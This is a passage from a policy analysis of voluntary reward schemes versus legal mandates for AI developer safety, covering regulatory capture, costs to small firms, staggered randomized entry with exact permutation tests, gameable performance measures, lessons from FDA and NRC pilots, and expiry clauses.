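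Supporters of self-regulation can also point to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US stockbrokers and has directors from outside the industry on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* compares a possible industry body for AI with FINRA. But FINRA is an odd model for a voluntary scheme, since most brokers must belong to it by law and a government agency oversees it. It also has thousands of members, whereas an AI body would start with six, any one of which could do the scheme great damage by leaving.

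If voluntary rewards replaced mandates, the developer with the most to hide could stay out. Firm C, from the first section, never joined its programme, so a discount for members could not have protected its workers. If all the duties in the three state laws became voluntary, a reckless developer could give up its refund, publish nothing and report nothing. Expulsion would also be a weaker penalty, because an expelled developer would face no rules at all. Corvane still has to publish its framework and report critical incidents after its removal because those duties are mandatory.

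Mandates and rewards are both open to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and then judge themselves by that definition. It suggests giving other groups, including government laboratories, public-interest organisations and companies that use AI, a formal role and the right to take rejected proposals to a government overseer.

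That would help, though few people work in the field. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California agency that receives incident reports. This isn't evidence that the report is biased, but the same few people may well write a scheme's standards, work for its verifiers and later for its member companies. Voluntary schemes seem more exposed to industry influence, because the regulator needs companies to join and may soften its demands to keep them.

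A scheme can also be captured if its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have covered too little to change what employers did. Making audits mandatory therefore does not fix a scope that is too narrow.

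Smaller firms have reason to worry about both approaches, mainly because of the fixed cost of hosting a verifier. Corvane's $7 million is 0.035 percent of its revenue. A developer with $600 million in revenue would pay a levy of $600,000 and could get back $360,000, far less than the same $7 million. It would stay out, and if customers and insurers came to expect membership, it would lose business to larger rivals that may be no safer. The large companies might also write standards that fit their own procedures but are expensive for everyone else.

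The scheme could charge small developers less, cover their hosting costs from the levy, and let them submit a shorter list of claims. A company with one model and 50 staff has fewer internal agents to monitor, and the state laws already exempt developers below $500 million in revenue from their heaviest duties. But the scheme shouldn't relax the tests for the most dangerous abilities, because a model that can help make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a small company develops it.

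On balance the evidence favours using rewards to supplement mandates. Rewards suit practices that are promising but unproven, such as placing outsiders inside the company, while mandates suit those that are well understood, cost little compared with the harm they prevent, or are too important to leave voluntary. A voluntary practice can later become compulsory. When California's legislature mandated safety frameworks in 2025, it noted that the major developers had already adopted them voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Illinois is about to make audits compulsory too.

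The scheme could have the regulator review each rewarded practice every two years and make it a legal requirement once it has proved useful and practical. Some developers may refuse to join if they expect their voluntary work to become compulsory. Others will welcome the requirement because they already pay for the practice and gain when their rivals have to pay for it too.

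## Testing the scheme while it runs

Before a regulator extends a reward, or turns a rewarded practice into a legal duty, it needs to know whether the reward made developers safer. It can learn something even from a scheme with only six or eight members if it plans the evaluation before anyone joins.

### What to record before launch

Difference-in-differences needs data on members and non-members, both before and after the members join. A regulator that starts by collecting figures from its new members has only one of these four sets of data, as Borck, Coglianese and Nash, in *Evaluating the Social Effects of Environmental Leadership Programs*, point out. They also warn that non-members are less likely to answer surveys. The law that creates the scheme should therefore require every large developer to supply the same records, including those that decline to join:

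- which of the rewarded practices it already follows, and how fully, such as the share of its AI agents' work that it monitors
- its incidents and near misses, under one written definition
- its spending on safety, in staff hours, computing and outside contracts.

The record of practices shows which developers would collect the reward for work they already do. The spending figures can show whether a developer funds the rewarded work by cutting other safety work. Developers could relabel ordinary engineering as safety, so the regulator should define the spending categories and check the reported figures against each developer's accounts. It should also ask for records from before it announced the scheme, because a developer that knows its baseline year has begun can postpone improvements so that they count as progress later.

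California still has time to do this, because SB 813 gives the state until January 2028 to set up its system for designating AI verifiers. The final text, on GovBuddy, requires verifiers to report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding. It doesn't require anyone to measure whether the developers that verifiers assess become safer, and it has no expiry date.

### Why counting accidents isn't enough

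Suppose eight developers take part for five years and none has a serious incident. Surgeons face the same problem when they estimate the risk of a complication that has not yet occurred. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule that after *n* cases without an event, the highest rate compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence is about 3/*n*. For these 40 developer-years, that is 7.5 percent a year for each developer.

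The rule comes from finding the yearly incident rate, *p*, above which a clean record would be surprising. If incidents are independent, the chance of none in 40 developer-years is (1 − *p*)^40, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 7.2 percent. To bring the limit down to 1 percent a year, the regulator would need 300 clean developer-years. With eight developers that would take 37.5 years, and by then the early data would describe models that had been out of use for decades.

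A clean record would also be weak evidence that the scheme had lowered the rate, as the example of six developers in the previous section showed. A single incident would be weak evidence that the scheme had failed.

### Drawing lots for who starts first

A regulator can create a fair comparison group by admitting developers to the scheme at different times. Suppose eight developers apply, and the regulator draws lots to admit four this January and four next January. During the first year, the late starters show roughly what the early starters would have done without the scheme.

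The regulator then compares the groups on a measure it chose in advance, such as the change in the average number of days a developer takes to fix a serious flaw. The results might be:

| Group | Change in days to fix a serious flaw |
|---|---|
| Early starters | −30, −24, −19, −12 |
| Late starters | −10, −6, 0, +5 |

If the scheme had no effect on any developer, these eight numbers would have been the same whichever developers started first. Only one of the 70 ways to draw four developers from eight puts the four largest improvements in the early group. The one-sided p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the scheme does nothing, is therefore 1/70, or about 0.014, the smallest this test can give. If the developers with the fourth and fifth largest improvements swapped groups, two of the 70 draws would give a result at least as favourable, and the p-value would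 be 2/70, or about 0.029.

If three of six developers are drawn at random to start first, there are only 20 possible draws. Even if all three early starters do better than all three late starters, the p-value is 1/20, which just reaches the usual 5 percent threshold. If a single late starter does better than a single early one, the p-value rises to 10 percent. Testing for harm as well as benefit doubles these p-values, so a trial with six developers could never produce a significant result at the 5 percent threshold.

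This test is exact even with very few developers, when standard methods can mislead. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) reports a simulation of a standard test with four treated units and 100 untreated ones. The test gave false alarms 16 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

However, the exact test can easily miss a real effect. If the scheme improved every early starter by one standard deviation, roughly the typical difference between developers, a perfect split would appear only about 14 percent of the time, or 49 percent if the effect were twice as large. Both figures assume normally distributed results. The regulator can't recruit more developers, but it can collect more data on each one. Hagemann (2018), in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small*, found that a related test performs well with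 only three treated and three untreated groups, provided the groups are large. Here, a group would be all the flaws reported to one developer.

The draw could also put the biggest developers in the same group by chance. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that such tests perform poorly when the treated groups are systematically larger or smaller than average. The regulator could pair developers of similar size and draw one from each pair, but that leaves only 16 possible draws and a smallest possible p-value of 0.063. Drawing two of the four largest developers and two of the four smallest is a better compromise because it allows 36 draws and lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.028.

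More start dates also increase the number of possible assignments. *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026) simulates state policies and has 56 possible assignments when one of eight states adopts a policy at each treatment date. Eight developers entering in pairs on four dates would have 2,520. But the regulator would still have only eight developers to learn from, and the last pair would wait much longer for the reward.

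### What can spoil the comparison

The test depends on the regulator assigning developers at random and keeping each one in its assigned group. If a developer chosen to start early backs out, its results still count with the early starters. Excluding such developers would leave only the keenest ones in the early group. Developers that never applied aren't in the draw, so the result is weak evidence of how the scheme would affect them.

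The regulator also has to name its main measure before it sees the data. If it tested ten unrelated measures at the 5 percent level, a scheme with no effect would have about a 40 percent chance of appearing to work on at least one. The Regulatory Review's *How Federal Agencies Have Used Rigorous Policy Pilots to Learn* (2019) lists proposals for agencies to register their experiments in advance and set aside money to evaluate them.

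A harder problem is that the scheme may also affect the late starters, through spillovers like those in 33/50. Bowers, Fredrickson and Panagopoulos (2012) give an example in *Reasoning about Interference Between Units*: election observers arrive in one village, and the people who were intimidating voters there move to the next. Comparing the two villages would exaggerate how much the observers helped the first.

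AI researchers change employers and read each other's papers, so late starters may copy the early ones. If the scheme cuts early starters' repair times by 20 days and copying cuts late starters' times by 10, comparing the two groups will show an effect of only 10 days. Late starters might instead put off improvements until they can earn the reward. If those improvements would have cut their repair times by 5 days, the comparison will show an effect of 25 days.

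As Bowers and colleagues explain, researchers can still test the hypothesis that a treatment had no effect on anyone, because if that hypothesis is true, there are no effects to spread. A low p-value would therefore be evidence that the scheme had changed something, but the only change might be that late starters delayed adopting practices. To check for this, the regulator could ask each late starter when and why it adopted each practice, and compare the answers with dated records.

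The comparison also ends when the late starters join. A year may be enough to see whether developers fix flaws faster, but not whether they gradually learn to game the scheme.

### Measures that change sooner

Serious accidents are too rare to show whether the scheme is working, so the regulator needs measures that can change within a year, but developers could game all of the obvious ones.

| Measure | How a developer could game it | Safeguard |
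|---|---|---|
| Time to fix a reported flaw | Fix the easy flaws and leave the rest open, or close reports without a real repair | Count open flaws, and retest a random sample of repairs |
| Seriousness of self-reported incidents | Describe serious incidents as minor, or hide them | Have outsiders grade the incidents without knowing which developer reported them |
| Agreement between self-reports and random checks | Report minor incidents accurately and leave out the rest | Draw the sample from the company's raw system records, not from its reports |

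Suppose a developer learns of ten flaws, fixes five easy ones in two days each, and has still not fixed five dangerous ones after 100 days. Its average repair time is two days if the regulator counts only finished repairs. If the regulator also counts the open flaws at 100 days each, the average is 51 days.

The seriousness of self-reported incidents is as hard to interpret as the number of aviation reports. If the incidents a developer reports become more serious after it joins the scheme, the developer may have become more dangerous or more honest.

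Random checks can help settle that question if the verifier looks for missing reports. Suppose a developer files ten incident reports and all ten are accurate. Checking only those reports would reveal no problem. The verifier then searches a random 5 percent of the developer's system records and finds two unreported incidents and no others. That suggests about 40 incidents in all, though an estimate based on two cases is very rough.

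Repair time for serious flaws is probably the best main measure for the staggered test. Random checks would show whether the regulator can trust the records. Verifiers would have to check the late starters in the same way during their waiting year, and the checks may make the late starters more careful too. Borck and colleagues call this the Hawthorne effect, after a factory where workers became more productive because researchers were studying them.

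Some performance measures could make companies less safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear plants, counts each reactor's unplanned shutdowns. Some industry representatives worried that operators would hesitate to shut down a reactor by hand if the shutdown counted against the plant. The agency tested replacement measures but kept the count, concluding that the alternatives would be less effective and wouldn't reduce the risk (NRC). An AI regulator could create the same problem by counting how often a developer halts an agent or withdraws a model as a precaution.

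### What two pilots taught regulators

From 2017 to 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, tested the idea of giving lighter product reviews to software makers that could show a strong culture of quality. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains why the agency concluded that it couldn't put the idea into practice under existing law.

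Only nine firms took part, because collecting the same information from ten or more would have required approval from the White House budget office. The FDA also limited the formal test to one approval route, which left it with few devices to study. It couldn't require participants to provide more, and the information they volunteered was hard to compare. It didn't set criteria for its first appraisals because it wanted to keep the design flexible, and the results were too vague to support decisions.

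The FDA did learn that a good appraisal of a company couldn't replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. That supports certifying AI models as well as the companies that build them. But according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, the FDA mainly concluded that the approach needed a new law, and an expert had told the agency early on that it lacked the legal authority.

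In the pilot, the FDA compared mock reviews under the new approach with its ordinary reviews, and only the ordinary reviews decided whether a device could go on sale. This is worth copying, and an AI regulator could spend a few months assessing which developers would qualify before it gave any rewards.

Before the NRC tested a new reactor oversight system at nine sites in 1999, it set criteria for judging the test. The system relied partly on figures that plants reported themselves. NRC's *Final Report of the Pilot Program Evaluation Panel* (1999) applied 19 criteria, many with numerical thresholds. The pilot failed four, including one that required at least eight of the nine sites to report each figure accurately, and the panel had too little data to judge another four. The panel still recommended using the system at every plant, and the agency adopted it at all of them in April 2000 after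 making revisions (NRC).

That decision was defensible. Reporting errors had declined during the pilot, and few of them would have changed how the agency responded to a plant. The agency had also said that it would treat a failed criterion as a problem to fix before expansion, not as a reason to stop. But under that rule, no result would automatically have ended the programme. Of the panel's 13 members, six worked for the agency and five for the industry.

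The pilot also gave the NRC little practice dealing with plants that performed badly. An AI scheme could easily run for years without suspending anyone, so the regulator should rehearse a suspension, including the public notice and the handover to an independent official.

### An expiry date with conditions

A legislature can set a scheme to end unless it votes for renewal, which makes it harder to continue the scheme without regard to its results. In the refund scheme described in the previous section, the state could admit half the developers in the first year and the rest in the second, then publish an evaluation after the third. Refunds would stop after the fourth year unless the legislature voted to continue them. The evaluators should be independent of both the office that runs the scheme and the developers in it.

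The law could state in advance what each result would lead to. The thresholds here are only illustrative.

| Result after three years | Decision |
|---|---|
| Early starters did better on the main measure in the first year, with a p-value of 5 percent or less | Extend for four years, and consider making the practices compulsory |
| The difference could be chance, but most developers adopted practices they didn't follow before launch | Change the reward or its conditions, and extend once for two years |
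| The difference could be chance, and developers adopted few new practices | End the refunds |
| Developers had reported less than 80 percent of the incidents that random checks found | End the refunds, whatever the other results |

With eight developers, the result in the second row is quite likely even if the scheme works. Officials will usually find an inconclusive result from their own scheme promising, so the law should allow only one extension based on such a result.

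Before deciding whether to change the scheme or end it, the evaluators should check whether it ran as planned. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025) warns that a pilot may fail because of poor implementation rather than a flawed design. If verifiers spent most of the first year waiting for access, the state hasn't yet tested the design. But if they had full access and developers changed nothing, running the scheme for another two years probably won't help.

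Developers may object that they can't justify the cost of hosting a verifier if the reward could soon disappear. The state can answer this by guaranteeing refunds until the expiry date for members that keep the rules. Expiry should end only the reward. Developers would still have to report incidents as the law requires, host their verifier for another year and keep supplying the data they supplied before launch.

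Data from after the refunds stop provide another test. If developers then drop a practice, the state had been paying for something they wouldn't do for free. If they keep it up, the scheme may have created a lasting habit or paid for work they would have done anyway. Records from before the launch can help distinguish between these two explanations.
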